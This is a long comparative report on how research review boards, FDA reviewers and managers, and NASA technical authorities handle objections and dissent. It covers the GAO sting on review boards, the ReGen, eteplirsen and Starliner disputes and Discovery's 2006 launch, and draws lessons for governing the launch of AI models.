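Minutes must record who attended, what the board decided, how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, and the reasons for any refusal or required change. They must also summarise the discussion of "controverted issues" and how the board resolved them. None of the five AI labs whose records were compared earlier has published a rule this specific.

If the implant study passed by four votes to three, an investigator could later learn from the minutes that the members had argued about the animal tests and why the majority was satisfied. The minutes might not name the members who voted against it, because the rules require only the vote count. The rules also do not entitle those members to attach a statement of their own.

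The institution must keep the records for at least three years after the research ends and let federal officials inspect and copy them, but it does not have to publish them. Boards don't always meet these requirements. When GAO examined the FDA's more serious letters to boards inspected between 2010 and 2021, the most common faults were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

### An escalation route for research on children

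The only published route past a board's objection applies to some studies on children. Boards can normally approve research on children only if it fits one of three categories, which limit the risk according to the child's condition and the prospect of direct benefit. A study that exposes healthy children to more than minimal risk, with no prospect of helping them, would not fit any of these categories.

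The board can refer such a study to the government if it finds that the study offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. HHS explains that its secretary, or a designee, then consults a panel of experts and invites public comment. Under eCFR's *Research not otherwise approvable*, the secretary can let the study proceed if it either fits an ordinary category after all or offers the opportunity the board identified, follows sound ethical principles, and makes adequate provision for the children's assent and their parents' permission.

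The FDA has a parallel process for products it regulates, in which its commissioner decides, according to WCG, a company that runs commercial review boards. HHS convened only two of its panels before 2000 but received more than 20 requests in 2001.

This process has stricter conditions than an ordinary appeal. A researcher can use it only if the board itself finds that the study could help with a serious problem. The person who makes the final decision does not work for the institution that wants the research, and the public can comment first. A company's chief executive who overrides a safety adviser usually faces none of these conditions.

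### A fake device and three boards

The best-known test of the boards was a sting by GAO investigators, which Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled several that the FDA gives as examples of significant risk. The investigators forged the researcher's CV and medical licence, kept parts of the study plan vague, and sent the plan to three real commercial boards.

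One board approved the study unanimously. It accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, although a search of the agency's public database would have found no record of the clearance. It never saw the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, but its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". It mainly asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level.

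The second board asked for the animal results, and one of its employees later called the plan "junk". A member of the third said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and that board voted unanimously to reject it. GAO then withdrew the study from both boards. None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence.

All three boards had the same legal power to refuse, so their decisions differed because of how carefully each read the plan. But three boards are far too few to estimate how often boards disagree. GAO had also chosen boards with relatively light paperwork, which may have made a lenient one easier to find. The test involved deliberate fraud, whereas most disputes are between honest people who weigh the same risk differently.

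The investigators also set up a fake board with a mailbox for an address and advertised "Fast Approval!" HHS registered it and later accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. A real company sent the board its plans for adding a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. Officials told GAO that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 applications a month and did not check whether the information was true. HHS later added a warning to its website that registering a board does not mean HHS has assessed the board's competence.

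ProPublica identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported that Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and announced in April 2009 that it would close. Coast lost its business because it approved studies too easily, a risk that an AI company's internal reviewers do not face in the same way.

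### What the government knows about the boards

Fourteen years later, GAO found that the government still did not know how well the boards protect people, because neither the FDA nor HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had measured it. Four reviews of the published research and of tools for assessing boards had found no validated measure. Measurement is difficult partly because researchers, sponsors and institutions also protect subjects, so a trial may avoid injuries with little help from the board.

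Refusal rates would not show how well a board reviews studies either, because a board that rejects few might be careless or might have persuaded researchers to fix the dangerous ones first. Experts suggested sending boards mock studies with known ethical problems, much as GAO had done, or having outsiders observe their meetings.

Inspectors mostly check whether boards follow procedure, and they seldom visit. There were about 2,300 active boards in 2021. From 2010 to 2021 the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year, covering roughly 13% of the organisations it oversees. OHRP averaged seven a year, covering less than 1% of those it oversees. The two agencies' findings are hard to compare, because OHRP inspects more thoroughly and completed only 29 routine inspections in those 12 years. Of those routine inspections, 52% found that a board had broken the rules, while 4% of the FDA's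 inspections led to its most serious finding.

A dispute over a trial on premature babies shows why compliance is a poor proxy for protection. The trial, which ran at 22 American sites between 2004 and 2009, assigned babies to higher or lower oxygen levels to see which better prevented an eye disease that can cause blindness. Fewer babies in the lower-oxygen group developed the disease, but more died. In 2013 OHRP found that the board at the lead site had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including the possible higher risk of death.

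Both oxygen levels were within the medical guidelines of the time, so the board could argue that the trial was close to ordinary care. The board had the power to stop the trial or rewrite the forms, but it did not see, or did not accept, that the risk required either. OHRP put its enforcement on hold while it worked out how to define a reasonably foreseeable risk, and it still had not finished that guidance in January 2023.

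GAO made four recommendations, including better measures of effectiveness and yearly assessments of whether the agencies inspect enough boards. As of GAO's latest listed updates, from 2024, none had been fully carried out. The FDA had found that commercial boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each commercial board at least once every five years.

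### Commercial boards, shopping and delay

Many boards now sell their reviews. GAO found that independent boards, which do not belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 25% of the investigational drug research in its data in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021. Several experts worried that for-profit boards would approve studies quickly to keep their clients.

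The companies' defenders reply that the companies have well-trained staff and more resources than a committee of volunteer professors. All six independent boards that GAO questioned agreed to describe their practices, and five barred people who ran the business side from serving on the board. University boards have conflicts too, because their employers want research grants. In a 2015 survey of academic board members, 25% of those who reported a conflict had voted on a study it affected. The FDA reached its most serious finding in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% overall. That is a reason for concern, but it does not show that the profit motive caused the difference.

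A researcher who is refused may look for a more lenient board. Section 46.112 requires approval by "an IRB", which need not be the first one asked, and the FDA's rules on boards contain no general duty to tell a second board about an earlier refusal. Kutz pointed out that a real company could have used the one approval in the 2009 test to begin testing on people. The test shows that this approach can succeed, but it did not measure how common the practice is.

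Asking a second board is sometimes justified, since the first may have been wrong, and the hospital where the study would take place can still refuse to host it. The Common Rule also limits the choice of board by requiring most federally funded studies at several American institutions to use a single board for all of them. The funding agency either chooses that board or decides whether to accept the one the lead institution proposes. This prevents researchers from comparing boards site by site, but it also removes the chance that one site's board will notice what the others missed. The FDA proposed a similar requirement in 2022, but its rules still left single-board review optional in June 2026.

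Of the objections to review boards, delay is the one that affects researchers most directly. GAO cites a 2019 RAND study of 263 government, hospital and university boards, in which the average time from submission to final approval ranged from about 25 days at government boards to 44 days at university boards. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks, and two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Federal rules set no deadline for a board's decision, and a slow board can delay a treatment that would have helped people.

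The usual reply is that boards can work faster without weakening their veto. Independent boards often meet at least weekly, while many university boards rely on unpaid members with other jobs. Some university boards also spend time improving a study's scientific design, which goes beyond protecting its subjects. The quick route for low-risk work also helps. But as long as studies need approval before they start, good ones will still have to wait until the board can distinguish them from bad ones.

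### What a company could copy

A company reviewing its own product could adopt much of the review board system without a new law. It could give a launch board outside members, exclude people with a stake in the release, require a majority of those present, record the votes and the arguments, and give the product team written reasons and a chance to reply. Its rules could also let the chief executive refuse a launch the board has approved but not approve one it has refused. The company could even create the board itself, as the FDA said in 1981 that researchers without an institution could use a board set up by a study's sponsor. But the company could not copy the law that keeps the rule in place when following it costs money. A hospital director cannot repeal section 46.112, whereas a chief executive who controls company policy might change the company's rule. Nor could the company give itself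 a regulator with the power to inspect the minutes, disqualify the board or refuse the data. It would also have to change what the board considers. Under the federal rules, boards should disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, but a launch board for an AI model would need to consider harm to people who never agreed to use it.

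## Medical devices: sign-off by the maker and disputes inside the regulator

A review board decides whether a surgeon may test a new implant on patients, but selling the implant takes two further decisions. The FDA must clear or approve most devices that carry more than a low risk, and the manufacturer must authorise the release of the finished product. The FDA clears a device by finding it substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and it approves the riskiest devices based on evidence about the devices themselves. Staff at the FDA or the manufacturer can object, and someone more senior can usually overrule them, but the rules require a fuller record of why they were overruled than AI labs promise to keep.

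### Who signs for a finished device

American medical device manufacturers have worked under a new quality rule since 2 February 2026 (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, 2026). The rule requires companies that make finished devices to follow an international standard, ISO 13485 (eCFR, *Quality Management System Regulation*, 2024), whereas the earlier rule set out most of the duties itself (GPO, 2015). A device made in breach of the new rule is legally "adulterated", and the FDA can act against both the device and the people responsible.

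Both rules require manufacturers to review a design at suitable stages, before mistakes reach patients. *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides by Tartal, cites an estimate that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. In 1990 Congress authorised the FDA to require such controls, and the requirements took effect in 1997.

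Under the earlier rule, each design review had to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The new rule drops that explicit requirement and lets companies decide whether to include an independent reviewer. ISO 13485 calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, but all of them could have worked on the design. When commenters pointed out the omission, the FDA replied in February 2024 that the standard gave companies enough flexibility to balance their staffing against the "important contribution of independent review".

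Even under the old rule, a design could go forward without the independent reviewer's agreement, so the change removed less power than it might seem to. The rule required the reviewer to take part and the company to record who had reviewed the design.

Under ISO 13485, a company may not release a product until it has satisfactorily completed the planned checks, and it must record who authorised the release. The FDA's earlier rule required companies to hold finished devices until a designated person had signed and dated the authorisation. The FDA interprets "approved" in ISO 13485 as meaning signed and dated, but the standard's release clause requires only a record of who authorised the release.

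Suppose a company makes 500 hospital infusion pumps whose alarms reach 57 decibels, when the specification requires 60. It can repair them, scrap them, or accept them under a concession, which is a recorded decision to use a product that does not meet a requirement. The company must justify and approve the concession and record who authorised it. A concession cannot excuse a breach of the law. The earlier rule also required a written justification and the signature of whoever authorised the product's use.

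The technician who measured the alarms has no veto, and a factory manager eager to ship the pumps could authorise the concession. But if a nurse later misses an alarm, an investigator can find out who accepted the defect and why. An AI lab could adopt the same rule for a model that fails a safety test, requiring the decision-maker to record the failure, give a reason for launching anyway and sign the record.

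The new rule also lets FDA inspectors see internal quality audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which they could not routinely see before. Several commenters wanted to keep that exemption, some because they feared that managers would write less complete or useful reports if inspectors could read them. The FDA replied that other countries' regulators already see these records. An auditor may soften a criticism that a regulator will read, but secrecy would let managers ignore the criticism without anyone outside the company noticing.

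### Europe's compliance officer

Article 15 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), the EU's main law on medical devices, requires each manufacturer to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance". This person needs either a relevant degree and a year's experience in device regulation or quality management, or four years' such experience without the degree. The manufacturer must employ this person unless it has fewer than 50 staff and turnover or assets of no more than €10 million, in which case it may use an outside contractor.

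The officer must ensure that the company properly checks its devices before release, keeps the technical documents current, monitors devices after sale and reports serious incidents. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023) suggests that the officer audit or sample the evidence, because it isn't enough for the file to contain the right documents. For instance, the officer might confirm that test reports are valid and that staff finished every required test. The guidance represents the views of member states but is not legally binding.

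Article 15 also protects the officer, who "shall suffer no disadvantage" within the company for properly doing the job. The guidance gives dismissal and other penalties as examples. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has no such protection. The European rule is limited, though, because a company could give another reason for the dismissal, and a contractor might struggle to prove why a client had not renewed the contract.

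Neither Article 15 nor the guidance expressly lets the officer block a release. The manufacturer remains responsible for showing that its devices comply. Under the guidance, an officer who cannot meet the role's obligations should inform the manufacturer. Johner Institute, a consultancy, argues that the officer's responsibility must come with disciplinary powers. That is a sensible way to organise a company, but it is an inference from the law rather than an explicit requirement.

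The officer's power depends on the type of objection. If staff have skipped a required test, the officer can refuse to confirm that the checks are complete, and a company that ships the device anyway risks breaking the law. If staff have done every test but the officer thinks the remaining risk is too high, Article 15 gives the officer much weaker grounds for refusing. A company could give its officer a veto in its own procedures, but the law does not require it to.

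The role may become less demanding. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the detailed qualification requirements, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* adds that smaller companies would face looser rules on keeping an officer continuously available. As of May 2026, the proposal still needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, according to Taylor's *Euro Roundup* (2026).

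### When an FDA reviewer and a manager disagree

At the FDA, a reviewer's conclusion is usually a recommendation. If a reviewer in the device centre thinks a new implant is too different from older ones to be cleared, the manager who signs the decision can still clear it. But a regulation summarised in BioPharm International's *Review of FDA Dispute Resolution Practices and Procedures* requires the file to include a written record of any significant difference of opinion and how the agency resolved it.

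An FDA reviewer, the company or another interested outsider can ask for a decision to go to a higher level. Under 21 CFR 10.75, an FDA staff guide explains, a supervisor may review any decision by an employee other than the commissioner, even without a request. The dispute can rise through several levels to the centre's director, who must decide it before it can go to the commissioner's office. Supervisors must rely on the evidence already in the file. If someone produces new evidence, the matter returns to the lower level.

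FDA (2009) requires every centre to have a separate process for scientific disputes that could significantly affect public health, with a deadline for a written opinion. An urgent case can go straight to the director. Work on the product continues in the meantime unless the director decides both that the appeal raises substantial questions about a significant risk to public health and that waiting would not itself harm the public. The director may have to decide this even when the dispute is over the director's own decision.

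A reviewer who loses can appeal to an agency-wide board chaired by the FDA's chief scientist. Members from the centre involved do not join its deliberations. The board checks whether the centre followed its process, considered all the relevant evidence and gave the reviewer a proper chance to object. The commissioner makes the final decision on those questions and may return the case to the director for correction. The procedure therefore works well for a reviewer whom managers ignored, but it offers less to one they heard and overruled, because the board does not decide who is right about the science.

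The FDA's drug centre has more detailed rules in *Equal Voice* (2010, revised August 2025). A decision-maker who disagrees with a group of specialists must explain why and leave them time to take the dispute higher. The final memorandum should describe how the decision-maker considered differing opinions. An employee who files a formal appeal writes a signed and dated dispute statement, which nobody may alter or remove once it is in the file. A similar rule against altering or removing statements could have preserved the original recommendation against launching Bard.

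The manager who decides a formal appeal should also sign the resulting regulatory decision. This makes it harder for a senior official to pressure a subordinate into signing an approval the subordinate opposes, and it shows outsiders who made the final choice.

In 2012, Congress added section 517A to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (reproduced in GovInfo's *Agency documentation and review of significant decisions regarding devices*). The section requires the FDA to write a substantive summary of its reasons for each significant decision about a device. The summary must document important controversies or differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Anyone then has 30 days to ask for a supervisor to review the decision. The FDA must normally answer within 45 days, or within 30 days of a meeting if the person requests one.

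Section 517A gives only the company that submitted the device, or plans to submit it, a right to the summary on request, so patients are not entitled to it. A company has good reason to request the summary if the FDA refused its device, but little reason to publicise reviewers' objections if the FDA cleared the device despite them.

The FDA's procedures forbid retaliation against staff who start a dispute, but staff have had reason to doubt that protection. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the agency had begun secretly monitoring the computers of several device scientists in 2010, after they complained to Congress and others about its reviews. The FDA said it was investigating leaks of companies' confidential information. Whatever the reason, the monitoring captured messages to congressional staff and would have discouraged other employees from speaking up.

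### ReGen's knee implant

On 18 December 2008 the FDA cleared a collagen implant for patients who had lost part of the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee. ReGen Biologics, a New Jersey company, argued that the implant was substantially equivalent to surgical meshes already on the market, which would spare it the fuller evidence needed for approval. The agency had rejected two earlier applications.

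The FDA's scientific reviewers repeatedly opposed clearing the implant because they thought it differed too much from the meshes and worried that it often failed and led to further operations. Daniel Schultz, the director of the device centre, cleared it anyway after an outside advisory panel discussed it in November 2008.

ReGen had complained of unfair treatment, and four New Jersey members of Congress had taken up its case with the FDA commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach. Schultz resigned in August 2009. The next month the FDA, under new leadership, published a preliminary report that found the agency had failed to respond properly to outside pressure and had kept people it saw as critical of the implant out of parts of the scientific discussion.

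The 2009 report criticized the FDA for departing from its procedures so often that nobody could be confident in the basis for the clearance. It did not conclude that the implant was unsafe or that Schultz had made the wrong decision. A director who overrides reviewers may be right, but keeping the critics out of the discussion makes it harder for anyone, including the director, to know whether the decision was right.

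The FDA then reviewed the evidence again and convened another advisory panel in March 2010. In October it announced that it should not have cleared the implant, because the older meshes reinforced or repaired tissue, whereas ReGen's product was meant to support the growth of new tissue to replace what surgeons had removed. The agency rescinded the clearance in March 2011, and ReGen filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards.

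Ivy Sports Medicine, which had acquired the implant, sued the government, and in September 2014 a federal appeals court overturned the FDA's reversal by two votes to one because the agency had used the wrong procedure. To take back the clearance in these circumstances, the FDA should have reclassified the device, which involves public notice and comment. The court did not decide whether the reviewers had been right about the implant.

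If the reviewers' refusal had been binding, ReGen would have needed better evidence or a different route to market, and patients who might have benefited would have had to wait. Instead, surgeons could use the implant for the more than two years the FDA took to reverse itself. Withdrawing the clearance could stop new sales, but patients who had already received the implant would still have it in their knees.

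### Eteplirsen and the overruled drug reviewers

The FDA's dispute over eteplirsen, a drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, left a much fuller public record. Duchenne is a fatal disease in which the muscles lack a protein called dystrophin. The drug's maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, sought accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a treatment for a serious disease based on a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Here the measurement was the amount of dystrophin in muscle.

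The main trial had only 12 boys. After about three and a half years of treatment, their muscles had an average of 0.93% of the normal amount of dystrophin. In a second study, the average rose from 0.16% to 0.44% over 48 weeks. In April 2016 an advisory committee voted seven to six against the finding needed for accelerated approval.

Ellis Unger, who led the drug office responsible for the review, thought the increase was too small to predict that boys would walk or live longer. He warned that the FDA would be approving "a scientifically elegant placebo" and giving families false hope. He also worried that approval would lower the standard of evidence for later drugs.

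Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, decided on 14 July to approve eteplirsen. She argued that the drug produced some dystrophin, that even a small amount might help, and that the law allowed flexibility for a fatal disease with few treatments. She also worried that, without approval, Sarepta would not have enough money to continue its research. That worry was more about future drugs than about whether eteplirsen worked, and it gave the reviewers reason to suspect that the company's finances had affected a scientific judgement.

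Unger appealed four days later. The agency's dispute board examined the case. Its chair, acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, reported on 8 August that she shared Unger's doubts about the evidence and was concerned about how early Woodcock had become involved and formed a view. But the commissioner, Robert Califf, had the final decision, and he deferred to Woodcock's judgement on 16 September. The FDA approved the drug three days later and published the internal memoranda.

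The appeal gave Unger a hearing outside the drug centre and delayed the approval until the commissioner had considered it, but it did not give him a second decision on the science. The board's main task was to check the process, and Woodcock had the authority to decide, so Califf could have accepted all of Unger's scientific criticisms and still left the approval in place.

Unger stayed at the FDA and could still refuse other drugs. In August 2019 he signed a letter rejecting golodirsen, a similar Sarepta drug, partly because of the risk of infections and kidney damage. Sarepta appealed, and Peter Stein, a more senior official in the drug centre, reversed the decision that December. Sarepta was able to overturn a refusal through the FDA's internal appeal process, whereas Unger had failed to overturn an approval.

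### What later evidence showed about eteplirsen

Later evidence has not clearly shown that Woodcock was right. The European Medicines Agency refused to recommend eteplirsen in 2018 because Sarepta had not adequately shown that it worked. The FDA had required Sarepta to report results from a further trial of the drug's benefit by May 2021, but Sarepta missed the deadline. Some studies have found that treated boys declined more slowly than untreated patients in historical records. Differences in care or in which patients received the drug could explain part of that result, and no large placebo-controlled trial is known to have shown that eteplirsen slows the disease.

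In November 2025 Sarepta reported that golodirsen and another drug of the same type had missed the main goal of a placebo-controlled trial, which measured how quickly boys climbed steps. The company argued that the pandemic had disrupted the study and that other results were encouraging. The trial did not include eteplirsen, but its result weakens the case for approving this type of drug because of a small rise in dystrophin.

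This does not prove that Unger was right either, because a small or poorly designed trial can miss a drug's benefit, and families had strong reasons not to wait years for certainty. His prediction that approval would affect later cases has held up better, since Sarepta could point to eteplirsen when it asked the FDA to accept similar evidence for its next drugs.

### Overruling reviewers to restrict a product

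A centre's director can also overrule reviewers to be more cautious. In May 2025 Vinay Prasad, the new head of the FDA's biologics centre, limited the approval of Covid vaccines from Novavax and Moderna to people aged 65 and over and those aged 12 to 64 with a condition that raised their risk of severe disease. Staff reviewers had supported approval for people aged 12 and over.

Prasad argued that even rare side effects mattered more because most people already had some immunity and the benefit to healthy younger people was uncertain. The reviewers thought the evidence supported wider use. The FDA later released documents showing the disagreement, so outsiders could compare the two arguments as well as see the final age limits.

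The FDA lets a centre's director overrule reviewers either to allow a product or to restrict it, so the reviewers' influence depends heavily on who holds that post. Under the rule for research review boards, officials can refuse what a board has approved but cannot approve what it has refused. If the FDA followed that rule, Prasad could still have restricted the vaccines, but Woodcock could not have approved eteplirsen and Schultz could not have cleared ReGen's implant.

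## NASA: independent technical authority and written dissent

FDA reviewers work under the director who can overrule them. Since losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA has tried to keep the people who judge a spacecraft's safety independent of the manager who wants to fly it. Its safety and engineering officers can refuse to agree to a launch, which sends the decision to more senior officials. The Administrator, who heads the agency, can still decide to fly.

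### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and they did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the seals had flown. The forecast was below freezing. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers left the conference call to talk among themselves. One of them urged the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to think like a manager, and the managers reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

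The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision had not known of the engineers' opposition. The objection had reached NASA managers, but they had not passed it on to those officials.

In January 2003 a piece of foam from Columbia's fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The investigation board found that safety staff depended for funding on the shuttle programme managers they were supposed to check. It also found that engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

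The board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA (2013) traces both its technical authorities and its protection of dissent to the board's findings.

### What makes a technical authority more than an adviser

A technical authority is a named person outside a programme's management who can formally agree to its technical risks or refuse to. NASA has three kinds, for engineering, safety, and health. The rules are in its requirements for space flight programmes, which NASA (2024) reissued as an interim directive. The directive was due to expire in December 2025, and NASA's list of directives showed the underlying requirements expiring in August 2026, so the agency may since have changed some details.

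Technical authority starts with the Administrator and passes down through headquarters officials, such as the chief engineer, to the directors of NASA's centres and then to individuals on each programme. NASA must fund these individuals independently of the programme. The money can come from the programme's side of the agency, but it must reach the centre in a way that gives the programme no influence over their technical judgement. Centre managers, not programme managers, sign their performance appraisals.

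Appointments are less independent. A centre's director appoints a programme's chief engineer with the approval of NASA's chief engineer, but the programme manager must also concur. A manager could therefore try to keep out a chief engineer known for saying no. The rules give the manager no such role in appointing safety officers, who are chosen by the centre's safety director in consultation with the agency's safety chief.

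NASA's technical authorities differ from advisers mainly in that decisions about residual risk to safety or mission success require their formal concurrence, which NASA defines as a documented agreement that a course of action is acceptable. If people or valuable hardware are at risk, the safety organisation must agree that the risk is acceptable. If human life is at risk, the people who will face the danger, or their official spokespersons, must also consent, and the responsible manager must formally accept the risk.

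This comes close to a veto over the programme manager, but the same directive makes the manager "ultimately responsible" for safety and success. It also lets the manager "proceed at risk" during a dispute if that seems best for the programme, provided that the next level up on both sides is informed. This clause makes much more sense for building a part that engineers may later have to replace than for a launch, which nobody can undo, but it has no explicit exception for launches. For a launch, the requirement for concurrence on residual risk is the better guide, and under it a manager who lacks concurrence needs a decision from above.

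### How a dissent rises

Any NASA team member who has heard the arguments can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. A Formal Dissent is for a substantive disagreement that the person thinks is important enough for higher management to review. NASA called this a "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020, according to its slides on *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023).

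The two sides write a joint account of the dispute that covers the facts they agree on, each side's position, reasons and recommendations, and the likely effects. A representative of each view must approve the document. It then goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that. In an urgent case, the two sides can present the dispute together orally and write it up afterwards.

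The joint document is unusual. At the FDA's drug centre, an employee who appeals writes a separate statement, and the AI labs' published rules do not require a decision-maker to answer an objector. At NASA, a manager cannot weaken an engineer's objection when summarising it, because the engineer has to approve the summary. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* explains that writing a dispute down makes it less personal and can lead the parties to settle it before it goes higher. But a joint text takes work, and a junior engineer may find it uncomfortable to draft one with the manager whose decision is in question.

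Management must record its decision, give it to the dissenter and keep it in the programme's records. A dissenter who dislikes the outcome or the process can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the Administrator. A dispute between a programme manager and a technical authority rises through both chains together, so the manager's boss and the technical authority's boss try to settle it before their own superiors do. A centre director can ask for a faster route to the top.

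The procedure sets no deadline for any of these steps and does not explicitly require a launch to wait for the last appeal, although a missing concurrence could delay the launch.

### Discovery's launch in July 2006

The best-documented use of a recorded objection came before the shuttle mission STS-121. The previous July, Discovery's fuel tank had shed a one-pound piece of foam from a large ramp, and engineers had since removed that ramp. The tank still had smaller foam ramps, called ice-frost ramps, covering the brackets that held pipes and cables to it. These could also break off and strike the shuttle.

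NASA tried to redesign the ramps, but a large chunk of the new version blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old one lost only a little foam. Spaceflight Now reported that engineers believed the old ramps would shed pieces of no more than 0.2 pounds but could not prove it. Senior managers sent the tank to Florida with the old design over the objections of Bryan O'Connor, the agency's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer.

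On 17 June 2006, at the end of a two-day flight readiness review, both men voted "no-go" and wanted a redesign before the flight. They still signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness, on which senior officials record their positions, but declined to concur with the launch. Harwood (2006), in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, reported that each added a handwritten note explaining that he did not oppose Administrator Mike Griffin's decision to launch, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station.

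Discovery was the first shuttle to fly with a system that NASA had formally placed in its "unacceptable risk" category, according to Spaceflight Now. NASA chief Michael Griffin did not accept the rating, which classed serious foam damage as both probable and catastrophic. In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, he argued that debris would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the crew could attempt a repair, stay on the station or wait for a rescue shuttle. He was also concerned that a long delay would compress the schedule for the remaining flights needed to finish the station before the shuttle retired.

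O'Connor acknowledged that the rescue plan had weaknesses. Nine people living on the station would put it under "a real stress", and the crew would still need a way home. A rescue shuttle would presumably also have launched with ice-frost ramps on its tank. The two objectors nevertheless said, in a joint statement quoted by NASA (2006), that the foam problem did not threaten the crew's safe return.

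O'Connor and Scolese had little reason to go further. Griffin, NASA's highest-ranking official, had attended the review and heard their case. They could have resigned or taken the dispute to Congress, but O'Connor did not think a risk to the vehicle justified that. He felt that the agency's leaders had listened, and was not prepared to resign or "lie down in the flame trench" under the launch pad, according to *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*. Scolese was satisfied that people had been free to disagree.

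The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that O'Connor had also wanted the no-go vote to push the decision up to Griffin. The vote succeeded in this respect. The officials who approved Challenger's launch had not heard the engineers' objection, but Griffin knew who objected to Discovery's launch and why, and he had to defend his choice in public. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. One safe flight is weak evidence about the size of the risk and does not show that the objectors were wrong.

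### Starliner in 2024

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the space station, and NASA buys flights on it but does not own it. Tests before the first flight had suggested that the thrusters might overheat, and thrusters then failed on both uncrewed test flights. NASA accepted the risk and launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward to dock. Four of them recovered, and the astronauts boarded the station.

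NASA then spent most of the summer deciding whether the two should come home in the capsule. When reporters asked in mid-August about rumours of formal dissents, officials replied that there was no consensus yet, so there was nothing to dissent from, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). The procedure has a gap here because a dissenter needs a decision or action to object to, so a long argument can wear people down without giving them anything to appeal. Staff could still have filed a dissent against NASA's earlier acceptance of the thruster risk, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did.

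On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew, and officials called the decision unanimous. Steve Stich, NASA's manager for the programme, described the discussions as tense but denied that there had been yelling.

Interviewees later gave investigators a different account. NASA's report on the flight, published in February 2026, drew on 66 interviews for its organisational findings. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes one person who told the investigators "There was yelling in meetings" and another who called the meetings "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Stich may have been describing different meetings, but staff clearly experienced more conflict than NASA admitted at the time.

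The report found that some leaders at Boeing and in NASA's programme presented data too optimistically, which discouraged dissent. One interviewee compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Some staff thought NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Columbia board had criticised the same reversal more than 20 years earlier. Roberto (2026) quotes a passage describing how leaders communicated "a posture of risk acceptance" that divided the team.

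Part of the pressure came from NASA's goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts, so that it would not depend on SpaceX alone. Investigators named this goal as one of three root causes because it led the programme to accept more risk. Technical authorities may be funded separately from a programme and still work among colleagues who think it will fail unless the capsule flies. They also need evidence. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, NASA did not use its limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator data, so it never fully analysed the failures in the simulations.

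NASA's outside safety panel found that the agency should have declared a mishap or a serious close call soon after Starliner docked, which would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation. Without a declaration, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Other parts of NASA did not concur with the programme, and many staff believed the only aim was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The Inspector General partly blamed the delay on ambiguous reporting rules.

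The result supports the people who wanted the capsule to return empty. One of its crew module thrusters failed on the way down. NASA officials said in 2024 that a backup had worked and that the astronauts would have landed safely. The 2026 report added that this was the last backup for that direction of control, and that losing it would have killed a crew.

NASA's system therefore worked much better after the launch than before it. By August the thrusters had failed in flight, SpaceX could provide another way home, and the agency's leaders were involved. Before the launch, the sceptics had only test data and two imperfect flights to support their case, and the programme was years late. A dissent procedure is most useful at that earlier stage, when the evidence is weaker and the pressure to launch is stronger.

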